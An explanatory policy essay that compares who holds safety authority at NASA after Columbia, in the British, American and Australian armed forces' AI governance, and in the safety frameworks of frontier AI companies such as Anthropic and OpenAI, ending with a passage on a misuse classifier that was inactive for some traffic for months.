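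In the arrangement NASA eventually chose, programme leaders decide on cost, schedule and performance, and can have those targets relaxed through their own chain of command. The technical requirements belong to the "institution", the part of NASA outside the programmes, and a programme needs approval from an independent technical authority to be excused from any of them. The hospital's equivalent would be a rule that the head of medicine can postpone the discharge tool or spend more on it as he likes, but needs the safety officer's approval to run it above the 1% limit.

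O'Connor did not expect waivers to disappear, since a spacecraft that met every NASA standard for carrying people would probably be too heavy to fly. NASA instead changed who grants them. He believed the board had intended this change, and thought NASA's governance and safety culture were as good as they had been for a long time.

### The arrangement in 2026

NASA still has an independent technical authority, but a reorganisation on May 22, 2026 changed the jobs around it. NASA made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer as well (NASA, 2026). The directors of the field centres report to him, while the directorates that run the missions now report directly to the administrator, Jared Isaacman. That could strengthen the separation the board wanted, because the engineering and mission chains meet only at the administrator.

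But Kshatriya also works on the schedule. In a staff message of September 20, which Cowing (2026) published in full in *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA*, Isaacman wrote that "Matt, Amit, Jeremy and I" were "putting pressure on the suppliers" to get valves and other parts back on schedule. The board had wanted its technical authority to have no connection with schedule at all. Pressing for a late valve is different from waiving a requirement for it, but if the valve arrives slightly out of specification, the agency's most senior engineer will be someone who has been pushing for its delivery. On October 13, NASA (2026) still referred to him by both titles and named the astronaut Christina Koch as acting deputy chief engineer from November 1.

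The safety office also has a new permanent head, Nathan Vassberg, who had been acting chief since December 2025. Kshatriya announced the appointment in a memo that appears in NASA Watch's *Nathan Vassberg* (2026). NASA's official biography, *Nathan Vassberg*, describes him as responsible for "policy and oversight" of safety work across the centres and programmes. That is close to the job the board criticised in 2003, but the one-line description does not make clear whether he can give orders to a programme's safety staff.

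After Columbia, Congress required the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that dates from the 1960s, to report every year on whether NASA was following the board's recommendations, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*. The panel's report for 2025 listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel wanted the authority to be independent of cost and schedule pressure and to have consistent standards, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. The panel worried that changes of leadership, departing staff and uncertain budgets would weaken NASA's oversight.

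In 2024, two years before the reorganisation, a flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested the independent technical authority that NASA had set up after Columbia. The capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Five of its thrusters failed on the way, and helium leaked in seven of its eight manifolds. In February 2026 NASA reclassified the flight as its most serious type of mishap. Investigators found that the NASA programme in charge had put its suppliers' success ahead of technical rigour, and that a hands-off contract had limited what NASA could see of the capsule's development. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) lists both among the root causes. *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026) reports that Isaacman thought the most troubling failure was in decision-making and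 leadership, not hardware.

So an independent technical authority did not prevent the kind of programme culture that the board had described two decades earlier. Still, the flight ended differently from Columbia's. NASA chose to bring the astronauts home in another spacecraft rather than in Starliner. It is hard to know how much the technical authority contributed to that decision, since thrusters failing in front of the crew are a much clearer warning than video of a foam strike.

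### How far this applies to AI

NASA's accidents are evidence about one agency that flew a few vehicles a small number of times. Nobody can rerun Columbia with a stronger safety office, and investigators study disasters far more often than the accident-free years of organisations whose safety offices are just as weak. Some support comes from outside NASA, such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's work on the oil company BP, but none of it concerns AI.

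A hospital can usually switch off an AI discharge tool and go back to typing, whereas a shuttle cannot turn back to the launch pad. At 200 letters a week, the hospital's safety officer can also measure the tool's error rate within about a month, which NASA could never do for the loss of a shuttle. This makes it easier for her to get her own evidence, the lack of which was a large part of the NASA safety staff's trouble. But the vendor may change the underlying model several times a year, and each change can make an old waiver or test result worthless.

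The findings about money and waivers probably transfer best to AI companies, because they depend on ordinary office incentives rather than on spaceflight. An AI company whose product teams pay for their own safety reviews and approve their own exceptions has the arrangement the board found at NASA. It is less certain that the result would be the same, particularly where the harm is small, frequent and easy to count.

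## Where do armed forces place officers responsible for AI?

In Britain, the United States and Australia, commanders and project leaders decide whether to use an AI system. Where a specialist AI post exists, its holder mostly advises, sets up procedures and passes on reports. Britain defines the post in the most detail, and on paper its officers also have a few powers beyond advice.

### Britain's senior officers for AI

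The British rules are in a directive called JSP 936. Its public part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers AI uses ranging from target recognition to personnel software, but excludes common office tools when the risk is low. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The Cove, an Australian Army journal, cites the November 2024 version as the British standard, although the ministry was discussing an update to its policy in December 2025.

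Each of the UK Ministry of Defence's main organisations, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The RAISO must make sure that every AI project within their remit has suitable assurance, and must create any other roles the work needs. The ministry recommends but does not require that large or ethically risky projects also have an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance. A safety or quality manager can also serve as the ethics manager if they are competent and independent enough.

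Under the directive, each organisation decides who becomes its RAISO, with the involvement of its head and its duty holders (the people who answer for the safety of an activity). The directive also gives RAISOs as an example of the "Commanding Officers and managers" to whom the head may delegate authority. A RAISO could therefore be a line manager with their own AI projects, which makes the post harder to classify than the hospital safety officer's. The ministry left the details of the role for a second part of the directive. Dstl's *Supporting Resources*, a page for a training tool made with the ministry's science laboratory, lists that part as unavailable to the public.

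### Who decides at each step

Suppose the Army wants an AI tool that scans drone video and marks vehicles that look like military trucks. Analysts check each mark before anyone considers a strike. The example is invented, but the steps come from the directive.

| Step | Who decides | What the RAISO does |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the ethical risk | The project team makes the assessment, and the senior leaders responsible for the system review it | Hears about medium-risk and high-risk projects from the person who answers for them |
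| Approve a minor or moderate risk | The Army, which can delegate the decision | Makes sure a process exists |
| Approve a major risk | A body for the whole ministry, such as its investment committee | No stated role |
| Approve a severe or critical risk | The second permanent under-secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally a minister | No stated role |
| Hand the tool from developers to users | The receiving organisation's RAISO must accept the risk of using it | Decides |
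| Trade ethical risk against military need | Nobody named | Makes sure that people identify and manage the risks |
| Halt a system with unacceptable risk | Nobody named | No stated role |

The level of approval depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A tool that mistakes a bus for an army truck could contribute to the passengers' deaths, so its risk without safeguards might be severe. If the project team counts the analysts' checks as a safeguard, it may rate the residual risk as moderate, and the Army itself can then approve the tool.

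The rating holds only while that safeguard works. An analyst who gets 200 marked vehicles in an eight-hour shift has about two and a half minutes for each. If the Army flies more drones and the number rises to 1,000, she has less than 30 seconds. She still checks the vehicles, but the check no longer works as the team intended, and the tool probably belongs in a higher category. The directive calls for risk management throughout a system's life, with reassessment when necessary, so somebody should notice the change. That person is most likely to be in the unit, which would need London's permission to continue if the rating rose.

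Uses of AI in weapons, and novel or contentious uses, "merit special attention" under the same rules. Even these projects go to the ministry's central AI policy unit only when the ethical risk is high enough that someone at the top of the department should own it. Whether a project reaches the unit therefore depends largely on the initial risk rating, and the people who make that rating usually want the project to go ahead.

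The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), which record a meeting of the ministry's outside expert advisers, describe how the team arrives at its risk rating. The team starts with a short assessment based on five questions. If the risk is rated medium or higher, the team should bring in specialists, and the highest risks need more senior approval with help from ethics experts. Panel members asked who would keep the risk log up to date and where the ministry would find the expertise. Both are practical questions for a RAISO, who may have dozens of projects and no staff.

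### The duty to halt

Under the directive's strongest rule, the ministry requires a safe halt to a system's development or deployment if the system presents unacceptable ethical risk, meaning that significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. The halt lasts until people can manage the risk well enough. A system in operation that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level".

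Suppose the brigade moves from open country to a city, where the tool wrongly marks delivery vans and the share of false marks rises from 4% to 12%. At 200 marks a shift, the analysts now have 24 vehicles to rule out instead of eight. The directive requires the unit to monitor the tool's performance, and 12% may well be outside the acceptable bounds. But no specific person has the job of ordering the halt. It would probably fall to the brigade commander, who answers for the operation and may be relying on the tool that evening.

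The RAISO at Army headquarters could remind the commander of the duty to stop using the tool, but the directive does not give her the power to switch it off. The duty is therefore weaker than stop authority, which belongs to an identifiable person. It has some force because the commander must stop using the tool once he accepts that the risk is unacceptable, but whether it is unacceptable can still be disputed. NASA also had a rule that anyone could stop an operation, and nobody used it to help Columbia's crew.

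The rule on trade-offs is less strict. The ministry accepts that ethical risks sometimes have to be weighed against operational effectiveness and military requirements, and makes the RAISO responsible for ensuring that people identify and manage the risks of these trade-offs. If the commander keeps the tool running at 12% because the alternative is to send soldiers down the road to look, the RAISO has done her job once the risk is on record and someone is managing it, even if she disagrees with the decision.

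### Where the British officer can say no

The RAISO has something closer to a veto when a tool passes from one organisation to another, for example from the ministry's buyers to the Army. The RAISO on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using the tool, and can presumably also refuse. Accepting risk is usually the operational head's job, so this gives a good deal of responsibility to a post that was meant to oversee other people's decisions.

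The other occasion is the use of foreign AI. Acting through delegates, RAISOs "must satisfy themselves" that the system and its data meet British policy. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that Britain relies on American technology for military AI, so this duty could matter a good deal. A RAISO who took it literally might have to refuse a tool the whole Army wanted if its American supplier would not explain how it was trained. When Britain sends its own AI abroad, the corresponding duty is only a "should" and applies only as far as possible.

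She may also struggle to get the information she needs from suppliers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from an American think tank, says the duty to monitor performance does not yet translate into concrete contract terms. Without such terms, a supplier might reasonably ask for extra payment for the data her judgment depends on.

### The annual statements

The executive board of each organisation must send the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that others could audit. According to the ministry's later review, the RAISO submits it. In either case, the Army is reporting on itself. The factory managers Dalton studied slanted their reports to head office, so the evidence may be more useful than the statement, provided somebody audits it.

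The same under-secretary approves the most serious ethical risks and, in September 2024, chaired the ethics panel. This gives one official an unusually full view of the ministry's AI, but the person who hears about an organisation's problems may have approved the system that caused them.

### What the ministry found after a year

*Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025), the ministry's review of the first round of statements, lists RAISOs in 17 bodies. The bodies include the Army, the Royal Navy, the Royal Air Force, the Defence Safety Authority, the nuclear weapons company AWE, the ministry's police, a steel forge in Sheffield and the regulator of defence contracts awarded without competition.

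The ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". According to the review, these officers are not responsible for technical delivery, for the assurance of individual systems, or for putting AI directly into operations. Most risks stay at the local level, and the people accountable for projects pass the more significant ones upwards.

That description is hard to reconcile with the stronger powers in the directive. An officer who must accept the risk of a tool at handover, or confirm that a foreign one meets British policy, needs to form some judgment of that particular system. If she relies on experts for that judgment, they in effect make the decision, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. Her signature would then resemble the one NASA's safety office put on a shuttle's certificate of flight readiness.

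The role also varies between organisations. At the contracts regulator, SSRO, the RAISO provides "expert guidance" on ethics and best practice, while a separate working group monitors how the office uses AI and reviews the risks. This advisory role is probably enough for an office whose staff mostly use AI on documents, but the Army may need a different arrangement for software that helps to choose targets.

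The RAISOs had little support. Some relied on technical experts who helped them on top of their normal work, an arrangement that had worked well on selected projects. In their statements, the RAISOs stressed the value of dedicated teams, particularly in larger organisations with many ambitious uses of AI. The most significant challenge across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. The ministry described its progress as "formative", but judged that governance in each organisation matched its level of AI activity. This was easy to achieve for the minority of organisations that reported they were not yet using AI.

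It is difficult to tell from the review whether the RAISOs changed any decision. It describes policies, training and communities of practice, but gives no count of systems refused, delayed or switched off, and the organisations concerned wrote the statements themselves. A low count would not prove that the officers were weak, since teams may fix problems before asking for approval.

The ministry's preferred next step is to put responsible-AI officers at working level, with a clear route for passing problems up to the RAISO. It says early examples have shown this to be "a model for success", but does not name them. Much of its description of the officers' duties closely follows the wording of an American proposal from earlier that year, which it also cites as support. The British endorsement is therefore only weak independent evidence that the idea works.

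### Pressure to move faster

The ethics panel could in principle have pushed the ministry for better evidence. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that it did not meet between February and December 2025, and that nobody had confirmed its future chair by the December meeting. At that meeting, a year into the scheme, members asked to meet more often and suggested that case studies should show who besides the RAISOs makes decisions about AI.

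Some of them also wanted the new policy to address the ethical risks of *not* using AI, and to present ethics as something that lets people decide with confidence. Ministry leaders argued more forcefully for speed in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter of June 10 in which they wrote that AI capabilities double every four months. At that rate, capabilities double three times in a year, so a tool that waits a year for approval could face systems eight times as capable.

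The same month, the defence secretary told staff across the department to treat AI more urgently and to find and remove barriers to its safe and responsible adoption. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* also promised that a new AI taskforce would work within "strict policies and assurance processes". A RAISO can agree with both messages but still have difficulty when a commander says she is the barrier to adoption.

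Outside assessments are more critical. A 2026 analysis by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and how people work with AI. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a machine-written summary, they regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capability. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) blames secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards for concerns about human control.

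Everyday uses of AI get less scrutiny. In November 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. That is consistent with a directive that excludes low-risk office tools, but if nobody collects the errors, a RAISO cannot look for patterns in them.

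### An officer in every unit

The American proposal came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) covers decision-support systems, software that helps a commander understand a battlefield or choose between plans. It recommends that military units have a responsible-AI officer, modelled on the officers who already handle occupational, weapons or test safety.

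This officer would teach operators what the software can and cannot do, pass on new research and guidance, and report AI incidents to a higher authority. She would also document harms, much as a safety officer often files the first report of an accident. CSET wants these reports collected in one place where developers and other units can search them, and wants the armed forces to consider publishing some of them.

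An officer in the brigade would notice problems sooner than a RAISO at headquarters. She would see within days, for example, that the truck tool was misclassifying delivery vans. She would also know the analysts, who might tell her things they would leave out of a form.

But the officer would have no power over the commander. CSET would have the commander decide when and where the unit may use the software, set the criteria for continuing, and adjust or end its use as conditions change. CSET calls the officer a "local, educated resource" and does not mention a right to be consulted, a veto or a power to stop the software's use. If the commander wants to keep using the tool at 12% false marks, she can advise him against it and report what happens.

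The officer's strongest source of influence is her report to a higher authority, so it matters whether the commander must approve it. CSET does not address this, or who would write her appraisal. An officer who depends on the commander for her next promotion and must send her incident reports through him is in much the same position as Dalton's staff specialists. If she can report directly to a safety centre outside the unit, the commander still makes the decision but has to consider what people at the centre will think.

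American mishap programmes also let safety investigators promise witnesses confidentiality, and the armed forces may not use statements given under that promise to punish anyone. A separate investigation deals with blame. This protection would be worth copying, because without something similar, an analyst who had approved a bad mark without checking it properly could risk punishment by telling the AI officer.

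A written restriction on the software can sometimes constrain a commander when the AI officer cannot. CSET gives the example of the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, a gun that defends ships against missiles. It can fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and according to a well-known protocol. If an AI officer could point to a similar limit, he would not have to win an argument with the commander about how many errors are too many, and the commander would have to explain why he was breaking the rule.

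### Safety officers and lawyers in American units

CSET takes military staff posts as its model. In the US Army, Navy and Air Force, the commander is responsible for safety, and the safety officer advises the commander directly. This access lets the officer raise concerns with the person in charge, which many company safety officers cannot do. It also means that the officer mainly advises the person they may have to criticise.

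Some individual activities are exceptions. On an Army firing range, anyone who sees something dangerous can call a ceasefire, including the most junior soldier. People accept this stop authority partly because everyone understands the danger and a few minutes' pause does little harm. The same rule would be much harder to defend in combat, where switching off a tool that finds the enemy could get soldiers killed.

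Military lawyers are a better comparison for an AI officer than range safety staff, because they advise on decisions that belong to the commander, who may not welcome the advice. Since 2004, federal law has barred anyone in the Defense Department from interfering with military lawyers' ability to give commanders independent legal advice. A unit's lawyer can communicate directly with the lawyers of the command above. The service's top lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, must approve lawyers' assignments, so a commander cannot freely choose or move them. These rules make it harder to punish a lawyer for saying that a strike would be unlawful, but they don't give her a veto.

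An officer responsible for AI who had the same protections could still depend on the system they were supposed to judge. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes a scenario in which a target is about to move and an AI system proposes a new plan. The available weapon has a larger blast radius, so the system updates its estimate of the harm to civilians. The targeting officer, the commander and the military lawyer then weigh the estimated harm against the risk that the target escapes.

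They all use the same estimate. IAPS lists underestimating such harm as one way these systems could fail. If the estimate is too low, the lawyer's advice may be independent but still based on a wrong number. She needs someone to tell her how far to trust the estimate, and an AI officer in the unit might be able to do this.

The law forbids interference with military lawyers' advice, but it did not stop Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth from dismissing the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Hegseth said he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks". A captain advising a brigade may conclude that unwelcome advice could harm her career, even if nobody ever interferes with it.

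### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created a more independent check in 1983, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, and approves the plans for realistic tests of major weapons. A major programme cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works. The secretary can still buy a weapon that did badly, but Congress can read the director's report.

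In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. The order did not change the director's legal powers. Hegseth described the functions he was removing as redundant and not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Testing continued because the armed services have their own test agencies, but those agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, and the cut left fewer people outside the services to check their work.

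The order came at an awkward time for AI testing because the office had issued a testing manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems only the previous December. These systems tend to need repeated testing because their software and surroundings change.

The Pentagon also changed its approach to responsible AI. It had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a 2021 memo from the deputy secretary set out how to implement them. Its Responsible AI Toolkit called for documenting the harms that systems cause, and CSET found in 2025 that the department was still working on a process to do this. In January 2026 Hegseth's new AI strategy directed the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. It also provided for a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive requirements not set by statute.

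That gives a body whose purpose is speed some control over exceptions to the safety rules, which is roughly the opposite of what the Columbia investigators wanted. But the body has no such control over rules set by statute, which is one reason the lawyers' protections and the test director's reports may last longer than the responsible-AI programme.

### The official case for speed

Some good evidence supports the American case for speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used an AI system called Maven to do targeting work with 20 people, when the same work had needed 2,000 in 2003. The paper also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who said in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. He added that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

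Commanders have long had to act on incomplete information. CSET cites a rule, made famous by General Colin Powell, that a commander needs at least 40% of the relevant information to decide but will often be too late if he waits for more than 70%. If a safety officer insists on another week of testing, the results may arrive after the battle.

But the same efficiency removes many of the people who might have noticed a mistake. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each is responsible for an average of 100 times as much output. Admiral Cooper's assurance about final decisions is compatible with almost any arrangement for safety officers, because the human who decides on a strike may have only seconds to consider the software's suggestion. A specialist probably has a better chance to influence the outcome earlier, when the commander decides where the unit may use the tool and how many errors to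 tolerate.

### Australia's accountable officers

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), made public in March 2026, makes an "Accountable Officer" answerable for each AI capability at each stage of its life. Australia has no separate specialist post for this, and the officer is usually someone who already runs the capability, such as its manager or sponsor. Each officer must document and accept the capability's risks, limits and controls before passing it to the next, and remains accountable for their own decisions.

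This makes it easier to find out afterwards who decided what, but it does not give the Accountable Officer anyone whose job is to disagree with him, apart from the lawyers he must consult early about AI in weapons. Assaad and Goussac (2026), in *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, think the policy reads more like a statement of intent.

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which is to develop ways of monitoring compliance, is the closest thing the department has to an internal independent check. But the department also wants the centre to speed up the department's use of AI, so the people who check whether a project followed the rules may be the same people who pressed it to move faster.

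## Who decides on safety at the companies that build frontier AI?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly write their own rules about who may release a model. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which describe how a company will find and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues found twelve frameworks in 2025, and the EU's code of practice and a California law now build on them. The frameworks mostly don't cover everyday faults, such as a wrong drug in a discharge letter.

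In armed forces, the AI specialist mostly advises and the commander decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a safety officer a share in the decision. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a group that advises its executives and a board that can overrule those executives. Senior executives decide at Microsoft, and a leadership team decides at Meta. Google DeepMind no longer names the bodies involved.

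### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out the policy. Much of the RSO's power comes from the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain what dangers its models pose and whether the benefits justify them. The report goes through four steps:

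1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for gaps and weak methods.
3. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or deploy.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Trust is an oversight body that can appoint a majority of the board. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The board and the Trust usually receive the report after the two executives have made their decision.

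The board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves if a comparison with Anthropic's rivals plays a major role in the case for going ahead. For example, Anthropic might find that a new model made a biological attack noticeably more likely than in a world without AI, but hardly more likely than rivals' models already made it, and rely on the second comparison to justify going ahead. The extra check is sensible because people in a hurry can easily persuade themselves that somebody else would do the same thing anyway. But the policy does not name anyone to decide whether the comparison plays a major role, and the people who draft the report choose its arguments.

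The RSO also approves individual decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, monitors whether the work gets enough resources, and receives reports of noncompliance. The RSO makes judgment calls about what the policy means as well. For example, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports if it releases a "significantly more capable" model. If the RSO decides that a model is only slightly more capable, Anthropic does not have to publish the analysis, so the decision can have the same effect as a waiver.

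The RSO's power over a launch looks like concurrence, since the RSO and the chief executive must both approve it. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them, and only the board could overrule the chief executive. The RSO's listed duties do not include halting a model already in use.

The RSO's one useful unilateral power is to judge that the public version of a Risk Report leaves out too much for outsiders to assess it. For the most capable models, Anthropic must then get an outside review. The chief executive, the board and the Trust can each trigger a review in the same way.

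### An officer who also runs research

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) still listed Kaplan as chief science officer in November 2026, with responsibilities that included technical research, testing models and reducing risks.

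Schuett suggested two posts for heading the first line, chief science officer and chief technology officer. If Kaplan still holds both his posts at Anthropic, he helps decide whether the company may release models that came out of research he helps lead. NASA had a similar problem before the Columbia accident, when a division chief with four roles had to assess his own activities.

There is still a good case for the arrangement. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an officer who knows little about a project accepts whatever the team recommends. A chief science officer can understand the test results himself, and a co-founder is harder to ignore than a newly hired compliance manager. Anthropic seems to have preferred knowledge and standing to independence, while NASA's safety staff had little of any of these.

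Anthropic's rules for complaints partly address the conflict of interest. Employees can report a suspected breach to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026). These alternatives matter because a complaint that Anthropic broke its policy will often concern a decision the RSO approved.

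### A policy that keeps changing

A veto is of little use to an officer who has no firm standard to apply. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new version also removed a pledge, described in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless Anthropic could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive argued that such a promise made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

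This probably weakened the RSO's position, although the officer's duties hardly changed. Under the old policy, an RSO who thought the safeguards were not ready could point to a written rule, which served the same purpose as the US Navy's written limits on its ship defence gun. Now the RSO has to persuade the chief executive that going ahead is unwise, and a competitor's launch is a legitimate reason to go ahead.

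But the old rule was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The rule also gave people a reason not to admit that a model had reached the threshold, because admitting it could have stopped the company's main work. An RSO who was also chief science officer would have felt that pressure more than most.

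Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more. They suggested, among other things, that the board should have to approve any model above a certain level of capability before Anthropic deploys it, whatever argument the executives use. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

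The blogger thezvi was more sceptical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that everything depends on trust because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. He still counted the veto points among the few commitments that mattered. He listed them as the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust, which suggests that he too did not distinguish the RSO's power from Kaplan's job.

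### OpenAI's advisory group and its board

OpenAI keeps advice and decisions further apart. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

The group works from two reports by OpenAI's staff, one on what the model can do and one on the planned safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving the deployment, testing further or adding stronger protections. In May, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside the Preparedness Framework to meet new legal requirements.

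On paper, the Safety Advisory Group has less power than Anthropic's RSO. Stelling and colleagues note that the framework lets OpenAI's leaders make decisions without the group's participation, so the group does not even have a firm right to be heard. The same leaders formally accept any remaining risk. That at least makes responsibility clear, because an executive who overrules the group cannot claim that it approved the launch.

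OpenAI's board has more explicit power than Anthropic's. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's policy contains no such clause, although a company's board can normally replace a chief executive who ignores it. However, if OpenAI's board overturned a launch after a week, the company could switch off the model but could not undo what people had already done with it.

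### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The table compares the five companies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta are based on Stelling and colleagues' descriptions of the companies' 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Who assesses a model | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | No standing body; employees and usually outsiders comment | The chief executive and the RSO together | No stated power to reverse; the board and the Trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
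| OpenAI | Staff who write reports on capabilities and safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's executives | The board |
| Google DeepMind | No named body | No named body since version 3.0 | An "appropriate governance function" | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | No named body | No named body | Senior executives with delegated authority | Nobody named, though internal audit covers the framework |
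| Meta | Staff, with outside experts where relevant | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Nobody named |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that took part in these decisions, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most tasks. Version 3.0 replaced the names with the phrase in the table. The councils may have carried on as before, but outsiders can no longer tell who is supposed to object to a launch, or whether that person works for the team that wants to launch.

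Version 3.0 also allowed Google DeepMind to defend a deployment by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Anthropic accepts the same kind of argument, but requires approval from its board and Trust when a decision relies heavily on it.

Microsoft gives the decision to people with line authority. It is the only one of the twelve companies that explicitly designates senior executives as owners of the risks, much as the US Army treats safety as the commander's job. Stelling and colleagues also rated its governance description as the most detailed of the twelve. Even so, the framework does not clearly define what Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer does, so the officer could have anything from a veto to almost no influence.

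### What the scores measure

Stelling and colleagues broke good risk management into 65 criteria and scored each company on every one, giving 780 scores in all. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice, 25% for a partial treatment, 75% for a good one with substantial detail, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

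They then grouped the criteria into four areas and gave each area a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. The average is 34%, the highest of the twelve. OpenAI came second with 33%, and a gap of one point is too small to mean much. The differences in governance were larger:

| Company | Governance score |
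|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |

Anthropic was the only company to score well on having an executive risk officer, receiving 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). But the researchers could not tell whether the RSO belonged to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which advises and challenges. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, so the scores do not reflect the 2026 rewrite.

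The uncertainty is partly avoidable, because version 2.2 already had the chief executive and the RSO making the "ultimate determination", and version 3.4 keeps those words. An officer who makes the final decision, even jointly, does more than advise. It remains unclear who challenges the RSO. Anthropic scored only 25% on that criterion because it asked for feedback at its own discretion and had no permanent body to argue with management. OpenAI scored 50% because of its advisory group. Version 3.4 improves on this by making internal feedback a fixed step and sending the comments to the board, but Anthropic still has no permanent group to challenge management.

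A framework can also get credit for promises that the company then breaks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which committed to sharing its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them.

### A filter that was off for months

One event in 2026 gave some idea of how the RSO's duty to oversee implementation worked in practice. Anthropic relies on classifiers, programs that scan conversations for dangerous requests, to stop people using Claude to make biological weapons. San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, some traffic from outside contractors who were rating Anthropic's models did not pass through these classifiers. About 50,000 people took part, in some 133 million exchanges.

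Anthropic later rescanned the material and found 1,197 potentially worrying conversations. It manually reviewed the outside cases that were not deliberate tests of its defences, and found no clearly worrying use that would have given anyone a significant advantage in making a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk because a safeguard it had believed to be active had been off for months.

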